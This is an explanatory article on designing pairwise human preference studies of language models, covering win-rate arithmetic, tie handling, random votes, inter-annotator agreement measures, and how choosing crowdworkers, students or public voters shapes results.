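# Choosing annotators and handling consent and confidentiality in human preference studies of language models

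## What a pairwise preference study measures

A human preference study compares language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by asking people, called annotators, which model's answers they prefer. In the usual pairwise form, an annotator reads a prompt and one answer from each of two models, then records which answer is better or, if the study allows it, a tie. Researchers use annotators because many chatbot requests, such as those for a cover letter or advice on public speaking, have no answer key, so a program cannot simply mark the answers right or wrong.

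Chatbot Arena, a public website that the research organisation LMSYS originally ran, made the method widely known. A visitor writes a prompt and receives two answers, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can ask follow-up questions before voting for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so that nobody can judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains. The site had collected about two million votes by October 2024, according to *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024).

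A research team can also choose the prompts and recruit the annotators itself. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* to test whether people prefer a chatbot's text or a small interactive web page that a model writes for their question. They showed each of 100 prompts with two outputs, labeled "Example 1" and "Example 2". Three annotators judged every pair and could call it a tie. The team recruited 428 annotators through Prolific, an online platform where people do research tasks for pay. The web pages won 84% of the comparisons with one text chatbot and 69% with another.

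### From prompt to win rate

The example from here on is a simpler study. A team wants to know whether people prefer model A or model B. The team writes 300 prompts, collects one answer to each prompt from each model, and gets three votes on each pair of answers, for a total of 900 votes. Thirty annotators each judge 30 pairs.

The result depends partly on the choice of prompts, since one model can be better than another at code and worse at letters of condolence. The prompts also affect how clearly a difference shows. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, compared the same pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask what they like, and on MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions. The variance in win rates from prompt to prompt was about 1.5 times as high on the Arena as on MT-Bench. A curated set can therefore settle a comparison with fewer votes, though for a narrower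 range of uses.

Next the team removes whatever would identify the models and shows the two answers side by side, randomly choosing which goes on the left for each pair. In the data behind *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators chose the second response slightly more often than the first, by a difference of 5.1%. This may be because they better remembered what they had read last, or because stronger models happened to supply more of the second responses. Random placement avoids this ambiguity because each model appears about equally often in each position. The effect of position seems to be small with human readers anyway. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual study, repeated 10% of its pairs with the answers swapped, and its annotators kept their verdict more than 90% of the time on average.

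The win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins, usually counting a tie as half a win for each side. Suppose the 900 votes are 480 for A, 300 for B and 120 ties. A's win rate is (480 + 60)/900, or 60%. Without the ties, it would be 480/780, or 61.5%. Studies handle ties differently. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) splits the ties and drops the votes for "both are bad"; Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, treat "both are bad" as a tie; Lee discards ties. It is also unclear what a tie means. Arena-style rating systems treat it as a sign of equal strength and move the two models' ratings closer together, as *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) explains, but an annotator may choose a tie because the question was easy and both answers are right.

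Majority voting changes the figure further. If each of the three votes on a prompt favours A with probability 0.6, independently of the others, at least two favour A on 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8% of the prompts. A team that counts majorities, as Chen and colleagues did, would correctly report 65%, while a team that counts single votes would correctly report 60%.

The study by Huang and colleagues shows how much a published rating can differ from the raw votes. They compared ten models trained by AI agents, using votes from conference visitors and people online. They received 1,685 votes in ordinary comparisons and kept 1,291, mainly by dropping votes cast before the voter had time to read both answers. Excluding conversations with web search left 795 votes for the main rating. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. People may like long answers because they contain more or because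 length looks like effort, and the votes alone are not enough to tell which. When Huang and colleagues adjusted statistically for length and formatting, the lead of a reference model from the chip maker NVIDIA over the best of the ten shrank from 21 rating points to one. A raw win rate therefore measures preference for the whole answer as it appears on the screen, including its layout.

### What careless votes do

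Some annotators click without reading. Suppose that attentive people prefer A 60% of the time, and that a share q of the votes are random clicks, which fall on A half the time. The observed win rate is then

(1 − q)(0.60) + q(0.50).

When 30% of votes are random (q = 0.3), Model A's expected share is 0.42 + 0.15 = 0.57, so its margin over an even split shrinks from ten points to seven. The number of votes a team needs grows with the inverse square of the margin, so it needs (0.10/0.07)² = 2.04 times as many. In general the factor is 1/(1 − q)², which is about 1.2 when 10% of votes are random and 4 when half are.

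Lee gives a rule of thumb for the number of decisive votes a study needs, n ≈ 2.63/δ², where δ is the distance of the win rate from one half. With that many votes, the study has a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need 263 votes at a win rate of 60% and about 537 at 57%.

If the team's 900 votes were independent, as the rule assumes, they would be enough to detect a win rate of either 60% or 57%. But each annotator here votes 30 times. Someone who prefers short answers will keep voting for the terser model, and those 30 votes carry less information than one vote each from 30 people. If each annotator casts m votes with a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the win rate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. At ρ = 0.05, a modest value, the factor is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45, so the 900 votes carry as much information as about 367 independent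 ones. That is enough to detect a win rate of 60% but not 57%. Lee found almost no inflation of this kind in Arena data, but that test looked at votes on the same prompt, and Arena visitors rarely repeat one another's prompts.

A study that fails to detect a difference between two models because it has too few votes has not shown that the models are equal. This problem is common. Lee examined 34 pairs of models on the Arena, each with at least 200 decisive votes, and found six within ten points of an even split. Detecting the difference in a typical pair among those six would take about 500 votes.

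The arithmetic of random clicks also depends on randomizing which side each model's answer appears on. A bored annotator may find it easier to click left every time. With random sides, those clicks fall on A half the time and distort the win rate as much as coin flips would. If the team had always put A on the left and 30% of votes were automatic left-clicks, the win rate would have been 0.42 + 0.30 = 72%, which would look like a stronger preference for A. Randomizing sides does not protect against an annotator who skims and picks the longer answer, because those votes favour the wordier model on either side of the screen.

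When a study compares two models, purely random votes can obscure which one people prefer, but given enough votes, they will not put the wrong one ahead. Random votes can more easily change the order in a ranking of many models. Zhao, Rush and Goyal took 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models, replaced 10% of them with random votes, and tracked three models. One kept its place, one rose five places and one fell five. The three together appeared in fewer than a tenth of the comparisons, so a few votes could shift their ranks.

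### Measuring agreement

Because three annotators vote on each pair, the team can measure how often they agree. Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same judgement. With three annotators, the team averages over the three possible pairings of annotators, so a unanimous verdict scores 1 and a two-to-one split scores one third. The measure is easy to understand but overstates reliability, since two people who choose between A and B by flipping coins agree half the time.

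Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the notation of Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, it is

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ)/(1 − Aₑ),

where Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ the agreement one would expect if each annotator kept to their own overall habits but chose without regard to the item. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for anything worse. The same 70% agreement can produce very different values:

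| | Both annotators choose A 50% of the time | Both annotators choose A 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both vote A | 35% | 65% |
| Both vote B | 35% | 5% |
| They differ | 30% | 30% |
| Observed agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Expected by chance | 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% | 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% |
| Kappa | 0.20/0.50 = 0.40 | 0.02/0.32 ≈ 0.06 |

If A wins 80% of the votes, two annotators who each picked A 80% of the time without reading the answers would agree on 68% of the pairs. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, so it can be low even when annotators agree often. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* treats this as a known paradox of kappa, which appears when one outcome dominates. For *BAIT* (2026), two trained annotators read 50 news articles and marked passages that might bias a reader. On one rare category they agreed about 45 of the 50 articles, but kappa was 0.23.

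In a pairwise study, the paradox can also depend on whether the team labels votes by model or by side of the screen. Suppose both annotators see every pair in the same order, with model A on the left half the time. Labelling the lopsided votes in the table by model gives a kappa of 0.06. Labelling the same votes "left" and "right" splits them evenly, which lowers chance agreement to 50% and raises kappa to 0.40. Readers therefore need both the labels and the win rate to interpret a kappa.

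Kappa suits two people who judge the same items. In the example study, 30 annotators and 300 prompts make 9,000 possible judgements, of which the team collects 900. Krippendorff's alpha can handle such gaps, and any number of annotators. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the disagreement among annotators on the same item and Dₑ the disagreement one would expect from chance, given how often each label occurs in the pooled data. In his simplest illustration, two observers agree on six of ten yes-or-no items, and alpha is only 0.095. For two annotators and 300 prompts, the cases in the table give alphas of 0.40 and 0.06, the same as kappa to two decimals.

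Conventional scales call some ranges of these coefficients "moderate" and others "substantial", but *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) points out that researchers do not all accept the thresholds. Preference studies call for caution because the same win rate can come with very different coefficients. If 60% of people prefer A on every prompt, two annotators agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, which is exactly the chance level, so alpha is zero apart from sampling noise. If everyone prefers A on 180 prompts and B on the other 120, the win rate is still 60%, but alpha is 1. Agreement measures whether annotators pick the same winner on the same prompt, not which model they prefer overall. In *WorldJen* (2026), a video study, seven annotators had 66.9% agreement and an alpha of 0.273, and their 2,696 votes still produced a stable ranking of six models.

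### Why agreement does not prove validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what the researcher wants to know. Agreement between annotators is evidence of reliability, but it doesn't establish validity. Artstein and Poesio write that two observers of the same event "may well share the same prejudice while still ...". For example, annotators who all mistake a confident tone for accuracy can agree on the wrong answer.

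*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reexamines older data in which three experts and five crowdworkers (people recruited online and paid by the task or hour) scored the same 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5. Each group was internally consistent, with one crowdworker's scores correlating at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. Yet the correlation between the two groups' averages was between 0.006 and 0.072. The crowdworkers' scores depended on which article was summarized and hardly at all on which system wrote the summary, so they were useless for ranking the systems even though the crowdworkers agreed with one another. The experts had also seen one another's scores before a second round, so the groups differed in procedure as well as skill, and the comparison does not prove the experts right.

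Agreement can also come from the instructions. If the guidelines told annotators always to choose the longer answer, kappa would approach 1, but the study would measure word counts. Real guidelines do this in subtler ways, as Lee, DeLucia and colleagues showed in *Common Law Annotations* (2023), using chatbots of the GPT-3 generation. Six pairs of researchers each wrote guidelines for scoring the same kind of chatbot replies on appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. Under the study's LEAP protocol, the two members of a pair scored 50 replies separately, met for a recorded half-hour to settle their differences, and tried again. Two of the pairs had to rescore the same replies, in shuffled order, until their average kappa reached 0.7, a common standard for publication, and both reached it in the second round. The other four pairs scored new replies after each discussion, and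 none of them reached 0.7.

Annotators in each successful pair had learned to agree with their partner more than with the other successful pair. One pair judged information content by how specific a reply was, the other by its length and factual correctness. Of the remaining pairs, two ignored the prompt when judging humanlikeness, so a reply that parroted the user could score well, while two others marked such replies down. Agreement was most consistent on appropriateness, probably because people already share an idea of what it means.

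Lee and colleagues then gave each set of guidelines to crowdworkers who had scored a kappa above 0.7 in a trial. For the four pairs that never reached the threshold, average kappa on humanlikeness was 0.37 between workers with the same guidelines and 0.22 between workers with different ones; for appropriateness, the averages were 0.42 and 0.38. A rule that settles a hard case raises agreement whether or not the rule is good. This mechanism matters more than the exact sizes of the differences, because the researchers scored their own experiment and used only English dialogue.

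Annotators can disagree without any of them making an error. Zhao, Rush and Goyal recruited four computer science students who cared about the task, gave them unlimited time, and asked them to compare answers to open questions such as how to improve the education system. On qualities such as reasoning and writing style, kappa never exceeded 0.28 and sometimes fell below zero. One student may want a firm thesis and another a survey of views. The standard way of turning votes into a leaderboard does not account for these differences. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) notes that it gives each model a single quality score and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the two scores, not on who is voting. A 60% win rate for A may come from voters who mildly prefer A, or from a majority who strongly prefer A and a minority who strongly prefer B.

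Careless voting lowers agreement, just as differences in preference do. If 30% of votes are random and A and B are evenly matched, kappa falls to 0.7² = 49% of its value among attentive annotators, so 0.60 becomes 0.29. A team that gets 0.29 cannot tell from kappa alone whether its annotators were careless or had different preferences. Zhao and colleagues therefore doubt that agreement can filter out bad votes on open-ended questions. They suggest comparing whole model rankings instead, since people who disagree on single answers tend to agree more on which model is better overall.

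### Four ways a vote can fail

An annotator who reads the language poorly or does not know the subject may be unable to judge the answers, but can still see which one is longer and sounds surer, and may vote on that. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that when experts rechecked a sample of votes using a search engine, they agreed with each other 5 to 10 percentage points more often than with the site's visitors. The paper attributes the gap mostly to visitors' mistakes and to factual errors the visitors had overlooked. Such mistakes can consistently favour the more fluent model, and collecting more votes then only makes the wrong result look more certain.

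An annotator may be able to judge the responses but not try to. This is the failure described by the formula above, and it pulls the win rate towards 50%. Attention checks and gold pairs (comparisons with a known answer) are best suited to catching this kind of failure.

An annotator may paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice, which takes seconds. The resulting votes are neither random nor sloppy, and agreement may well rise if several annotators use the same chatbot. The team is then partly measuring a machine's preferences, which can differ greatly from those of people. In *PARIKSHA*, when human annotators judged that both answers contained made-up content, they still picked a winner in 53% of cases, while the language model tested as a judge did so in 87%.

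Finally, an annotator may be competent, attentive and honest but still be the wrong person to ask. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that experts unanimously chose one winner and crowdworkers unanimously chose the other on 9.2% of the comparisons examined. Suppose the example team recruits students to test a chatbot for pensioners, and students prefer A 60% of the time while pensioners prefer it 45% of the time. Even if every vote is sincere and the checks find no problems, collecting 9,000 votes instead of 900 would only give a more precise estimate of the students' preference.

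## Deciding whose preferences to collect

The right annotators depend on the claim the team wants to make. "Users prefer A" is a claim about people who use the product, while "the public prefers A" is a claim about a population that may include many people who have never used a chatbot. "A gives the better answer" is often a claim about correctness, which a vote among people who do not know the subject cannot settle.

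### Matching annotators to the claim

To learn what users like, a team needs annotators who resemble the users in experience and language, and who ideally bring their own questions. It should not tell them what a good answer is, because it wants to measure their own idea of one. To learn what a population values, the team must also record its annotators' age, region and anything else likely to affect their preferences, so that it can compare them with that population. In both cases, disagreement between annotators is part of the result.

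To learn which answer is correct, the team needs people who can check the answers and apply the same definition of "correct". Guidelines and training help, and disagreement usually means somebody has made a mistake.

One product can raise several of these questions. For a medical chatbot, patients can judge whether an answer is clear, and doctors can judge whether the dose is right. A win rate that pooled their votes would not measure either clarity or dosing accuracy.

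### Where annotators come from

Crowd platforms let researchers filter workers by background and track record. Chen and colleagues used many such filters when comparing chatbot text with generated web pages. All 428 annotators were native English speakers in the United States who regularly used chatbots, had a job and held at least a bachelor's degree. Each had completed more than 1,000 earlier tasks with an approval rate above 90%, and was paid $16 an hour. Agreement between them, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators), was 0.525, which the team calls moderate. The study had no unfiltered group for comparison, so the filters' effect on agreement is unknown. The filters suit a claim about experienced chatbot users but would work badly for a study of pensioners, because only 2.3% of the annotators, about ten people, were 65 or older.

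In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used the same platform, Prolific, to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Outside the UK and the US, Prolific's workers are mostly in Europe and North America, so the team ran 33 national studies with quotas to keep the countries with the most workers from filling the sample. For the UK and the US, the team used samples that matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Participants answered a survey about their background and values, then put a question to up to four models at once and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100.

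A code links every rating to the participant's profile, so other researchers can recompute the results for a particular group. The average participant spent 70 minutes, which comes to £10.50 at £9 an hour. The sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and *PLURAL* (2026) criticises the dataset for leaning towards Western countries.

Students are useful when a study needs a skill that is common at a university but rare on a crowd platform. In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) needed people who could judge Estonian prose, so they recruited computer science undergraduates from an artificial intelligence course taught in Estonian and offered extra course credit. Ninety-nine students signed up and 74 finished, 95% of whom gave Estonian as their first language. Each judged 24 pairs of conversations, which took a median of 2 hours and 24 minutes, or six minutes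 a pair. Paying them $16 an hour would have cost roughly $2,800.

The researchers chose which models to compare so that each comparison tested a single choice in how they had built their own models. But 26 of the 100 batches of pairs they prepared went unjudged. Each pair also went to only one student, so the study can't show how often two students would agree on the same pair. Computer science undergraduates are well placed to judge which answer is in more natural Estonian, but they are a weaker guide to what Estonians in general want from a chatbot. Whether students judge as carefully as crowdworkers, and whether course credit leaves them free to decline, are separate questions.

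The labels "in-house" and "vendor" can overlap when researchers hire trained annotators. *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes its annotation as in-house. A team leader checked the work of 15 native English speakers, who judged 1,242 pairs of answers for about $15 an hour. Butenko, who led that work, writes in *Modeling human preference* that the annotators came from Mindrift, an annotation platform. Readers therefore learn more from how closely the researchers supervised the annotators than from either label.

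Here the team supervised annotators closely. Each annotator did five training tasks and received detailed feedback on every one, and the team revised its guidelines when annotators found them hard to apply. Annotators took 10 to 15 minutes to judge a pair on five criteria and write their reasons, and earned $2.50 to $3.75 for that time. A limit of 30 tasks a day kept the fastest workers from dominating.

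The drawback of such a small team is that the result depends on the tastes of 15 people, who each judged about 87 pairs. If votes by the same person correlate at 0.05, as in the earlier example, the 1,242 judgements provide only as much information about general preferences as 234 independent ones.

Vendors can also supply much larger groups. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a project at Meta, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) hired 3,603 annotators in five countries through a data-labelling platform. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country.

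Visitors to a public site vote for free and ask what they like, but the researcher cannot choose who takes part. Dorkin and colleagues also ran an Estonian site of this kind, which gathered about 15,000 votes on more than 50 models in nine months. The team's best model had received only 110 of those votes, so its rating was uncertain by about 50 points in either direction. It shared first rank with a model rated 73 points higher because their margins of error overlapped.

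Unpaid voters also select themselves. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, reports that the site's users tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools, partly because the project advertises through schools and institutions. Visitors may also type short prompts to test the models instead of doing real work with them, and the site's French framing may lead them to ask more questions about French culture than they would in daily life.

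These designs differ in who supplies the prompts and in how far the researchers define a good answer:

| Design | Annotators | Source of the prompts | Standard given to annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 428 crowdworkers | A language model, to the researchers' plan | Seven criteria and an overall preference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 crowdworkers | The participants | None, by design |
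| Dorkin and colleagues | 74 students | Researchers, mostly by translating existing prompts | Written definitions of each criterion |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | 15 trained annotators | Existing datasets | Detailed guidelines, training and feedback |
| Estonian public site | Unknown visitors | The visitors | None |

### Who votes on Arena

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is still open to everyone. According to Arena's *FAQ*, people may vote as often as they like, but only votes made while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings. The same page describes the voters as AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and "everyday users", but does not give the number in each group. The site's leaderboard policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), has detailed rules for models, such as a minimum of 1,000 votes before a model can appear on the leaderboard, but none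 on who may vote. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records that since September 2025 the site has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns. This may catch people who vote arbitrarily, but it does not show who the remaining voters are.

Outside researchers know little more about the voters. In August 2024 LMSYS released a log of 1.8 million votes, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analyses. The log gives the language of each prompt and a scrambled identifier derived from the voter's network address, but no age, country or occupation. The identifier is imprecise, since people on a shared network may look like one voter, and someone who votes at home and at work may look like two.

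The identifiers are good enough to show that voters' standards change. Among pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed from May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose by 1.90 points a month among votes from the same identifier, so new, stricter voters cannot fully explain the rise. People probably got used to better models. But the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. A claim about how many users find both answers bad therefore needs a date, which seems to matter less for a claim about which of two models they prefer.

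Arena's votes are evidence of which models its visitors prefer on the questions they choose to ask. It is unknown whether other users have the same preferences, and the answer affects model development as well as the leaderboard. In *How It Works*, Arena tells voters that it shares some of their feedback with developers to help them build better models "for people like you". If Arena's voters differ from most users, a developer who follows their votes will improve its models mainly for people like those voters.

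### Selecting annotators who agree with the researchers

AI companies have sometimes chosen annotators partly for agreeing with the company's own views. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI selected contractors partly by how well their judgements matched those of its researchers. In 2023, Meta selected annotators for its Llama 2 models partly by their agreement with company guidelines.

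The objection is that such a test builds the selectors' views into the result. Kirk and colleagues make the related criticism that data labelling often relies on a technology provider's narrow specification of which outputs are preferable, so they gave their own participants no guidelines.

A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 40% of applicants like short answers and choose the terser model, A, 70% of the time. The other 60% like detail and choose A 35% of the time. If the team hired everyone, A's win rate would be 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 49%. But the researchers like short answers themselves, and their test passes 80% of the applicants who share this taste and 40% of the others. People who like short answers now make up 0.32/(0.32 + 0.24), or four sevenths, of the annotators. A's win rate becomes

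(4/7)(0.70) + (3/7)(0.35) = 55%.

The test has changed the winner, although every annotator is careful and honest.

One argument for such tests is that some judgements need a shared standard that people have to learn. For the ELOQUENT dataset, judging truthfulness meant checking the models' factual claims and giving sources. An annotator who skips this and relies on a confident tone is making a mistake that there is no reason to preserve in a study of correctness. If a company wants to know whether a model follows the company's rules on, say, medical advice, the right people to ask are annotators who apply those rules as the company does.

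This defence is weaker for matters of taste. Annotators found it hard to judge which answer was more natural, so the ELOQUENT team told them to look for "AI-sounding" phrases such as "Certainly! Here's…". A model that opens its answers this way may lose comparisons on naturalness because of the instruction, even if readers don't mind the phrase. Butenko heard so many reasonable views within the team that she came to doubt whether "objective" guidelines were possible.

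A team can test annotators for skill without testing for taste by using only items whose answers it can verify, such as pairs in which one response gives a false date or ignores an instruction. If the study is about what users like, the test should not include pairs where the researchers' choice is only a matter of preference.

### How background changes the ranking

Recruiting a varied group costs more, so it matters whether different groups rank models differently. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) tested this in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* with 23,404 Prolific participants in the UK and the US. For their project, HUMAINE, they defined 22 groups by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, with about 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons in each. Participants chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, and picked a winner or a tie.

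Age affected the rankings most. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and did better with older people.

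Some of this movement is probably noise, since many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart. But noise alone does not easily explain why age mattered about twice as much as ethnicity, because the groups were of similar size. A more serious problem is that participants chose their own topics. Older people may have wanted the same things from an answer but asked different questions, which different models answered best. The three researchers also work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that careful recruitment matters.

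Kirk and colleagues found that rankings of an earlier generation of models differed by participants' region. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Their sample was much smaller, and they found that even random groups of 100 people produced noisy rankings, so these individual shifts deserve little weight.

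Their more useful experiment tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew groups of participants, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and looked at how the rest of the sample had rated that model. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. In the US sample, groups of 100 men made worse choices for the whole sample than mixed groups of 100. Groups of 100 White participants chose well for the whole sample on average, but left non-White participants with models they liked less. No model suited everyone, and even the most popular one was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared among the opening replies.

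A team needs far more votes to report results by group than to produce a single ranking. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reanalyses a later version of the HUMAINE data, which has 174,000 votes on 33 models. Its comparison by ethnicity keeps 15 models, which form 105 pairs. The largest ethnic group contributed 14,266 votes. The smallest contributed 1,392, or about 13 per pair, while Lee's rule of thumb calls for 263 votes for a single pair with a 60% win rate. A statistical model can pool information across pairs, but a small group's ranking then depends heavily on that model's assumptions.

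### What a representative sample represents

A sample can be representative in some respects and not in others. Kirk and colleagues' British and American samples were matched to the census on three traits, though some differences from recent census figures remained. Zhang and colleagues use "representative" more strictly. They call their survey of 15,000 people in five countries nationally representative because the polling company YouGov matched it to each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and also on race in the US. From their 3,603 paid annotators, they selected 2,215 to balance age, gender and ethnicity, and they call this group only "balanced". Neither kind of matching guarantees that people who do online surveys or tasks are as interested in AI as the wider population.

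Weighting can correct a known imbalance. Suppose half the votes in the example study come from people under 35, who prefer A 60% of the time, and half from older people, who prefer it 45% of the time. The raw win rate is 52.5%. If only a fifth of the product's users are under 35, the weighted win rate is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 48%, and B is ahead. Petrova and colleagues used census figures to make this kind of adjustment. Weighting makes the estimate less precise. Each older person's vote now counts four times as much as a younger person's, so 900 votes carry only as much information as about 660 equally weighted ones. Weighting also cannot compensate for a group the team did not recruit at all.

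Even a well-chosen group of annotators can only pick from the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If both models give secular answers, the team cannot see this difference in the votes, however many religious people it recruits.

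The YouGov survey suggests that this happens often. Participants chose between answers that the researchers had prepared to express contrasting values, and their preferences varied widely within every country. The usual English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of those preferences. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt in the ordinary way, at least one expressed traditional values 15% of the time. Asking for four answers with "diverse values" raised this to 60%.

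That method suits a study of what a population values. A team ranking two existing products has to show the answers the products actually give, and it will not learn from the win rate what people would have chosen from a wider range of answers.

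## Crowdworkers and students compared

Few researchers have given crowdworkers and students the same task, and those researchers also selected, paid or instructed the two groups differently. A gap in the quality of the groups' work may therefore come from the selection, pay or instructions.

### Four groups judge the same chatbots

*Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2024) is the closest to a preference study. The study used 400 conversations of 30 turns each between people and four chatbots. Forty-six students talked to the chatbots and judged them straight afterwards. Eight other students, three chatbot developers and 32 crowdworkers from the annotation company Surge judged conversations they had only read. All were native English speakers and saw the same instructions. They rated conversations from 1 to 5 on eight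 qualities, including relevance, grammar and overall quality. They also compared pairs of conversations and chose the one in which the chatbot did better on each quality.

Finch and colleagues then calculated effect sizes, which are standardized measures of the gap each group saw between every two chatbots. Excluding the developers, effect sizes based on ratings rarely differed by more than 0.2 between groups. Those based on pairwise choices varied more. The developers differed most from the other groups, often by more than 0.4, probably because they saw larger gaps between the chatbots. In win rates, a difference of 0.4 roughly means that two chatbots each win half their comparisons in one group, while in another group one wins half and the other wins 70%.

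Finch and colleagues recommend ratings because they are more stable, and advise against using developers to find out what ordinary people think. The case against pairwise choices is weaker than it looks, partly because the effect sizes for ratings and choices come from different formulas, so 0.2 on one scale does not equal 0.2 on the other. A choice between two options carries less information than a five-point rating, which makes it noisier for any group of annotators. The annotators also had to compare two long conversations, which is harder than comparing two answers to the same prompt.

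The full results also include agreement on individual conversations, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Averaged over the eight qualities, the figures are:

| | Ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers with one another | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Students who read, with one another | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Students who read, with crowdworkers | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Students who chatted, with crowdworkers | 0.20 | 0.10 |
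| Students who read, with students who chatted | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Students who only read the conversations agreed with the crowdworkers about as often as with fellow students who had chatted, so being a student made little difference here. On overall quality, alpha was −0.15 among the students who only read, compared with 0.47 among the crowdworkers. The low figure should not count against the students much, because it rests on only 19 pairs that two students both judged, and a few changed votes would change it a lot.

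The chatbots date from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Current models often differ in subtler ways, which may leave more room for groups to disagree, so the ratings may not be as stable today.

Recruiting students to rate conversations is probably still hard. Finch and colleagues advertised several times for students to read and judge conversations, but few showed interest. Over several months, the eight who joined rated only 228 of the 400 conversations, while the crowdworkers rated all of them. Finding students to talk to the chatbots had been easy, probably because chatting is more fun than reading other people's chats. A team that relies on students could let them write their own prompts, if its research question allows that.

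### Tasks with a right answer

Accuracy is easier to compare when a task has an answer key. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked people to decide whether "they" in Reddit comments referred to a group, to nobody in particular (as in "any expert worth their salt"), or to one specific person. Each annotator labelled 48 comments, which took about an hour. Hartmann's own labels served as the key, and a colleague's independent labels agreed closely with them (kappa = 0.83).

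Seven students at the University of Zurich averaged 80.8% correct. On Prolific, 41 crowdworkers who listed "English language" among their skills averaged 68.5%, and 25 who did not averaged 69.0%. The 12-point gap between students and crowdworkers was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). If the groups were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. A sample of seven students is too small to establish whether students are more accurate than crowdworkers.

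The recruitment also favoured the students. Hartmann chose them for their good results in linguistics classes, and two had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English. The crowdworkers had only ticked a box on their profile, from which Hartmann evidently could not predict how well they would do. The students did better even though English was their second language and the crowdworkers' first. This suggests that course results are a better guide to skill than a self-description, which would help a team choose annotators within either group.

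*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared crowdworkers and students on an easier and a harder version of one task, using 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the easier version, annotators chose which aspects of the restaurant a sentence judged, such as food or price, and whether the opinion was positive, negative, neutral or mixed. In the harder version, they also marked the exact words that named the aspect. Three students and three crowdworkers labelled each batch of 200 sentences. The crowdworkers earned £9 an hour on Prolific, and the students received course credit.

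The researchers measured agreement with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how far two annotators' labels overlap. On the easier task, crowdworkers scored 79.0 and students 63.4. But two students had misread the guidelines and labelled every aspect in every sentence, putting "neutral" for those the sentence did not mention. Student agreement fell to about 51 and 52 in two of the five batches, since one annotator making this mistake lowers agreement in two of a batch's three pairings. In the other three batches, students averaged 83 and crowdworkers 78. Donhauser and colleagues also added a warning about this mistake to the crowdworkers' screen, so the crowdworkers had clearer instructions. The easier task therefore gives no good reason to prefer either group.

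On the harder task, students scored 50.5 and crowdworkers 32.4. Crowdworkers often marked phrases that were too long, or split one phrase into several. The groups scored similarly in the first two batches, and the students' lead came from the last three. Since only three crowdworkers did each batch, a few careless or confused people could account for much of that lead.

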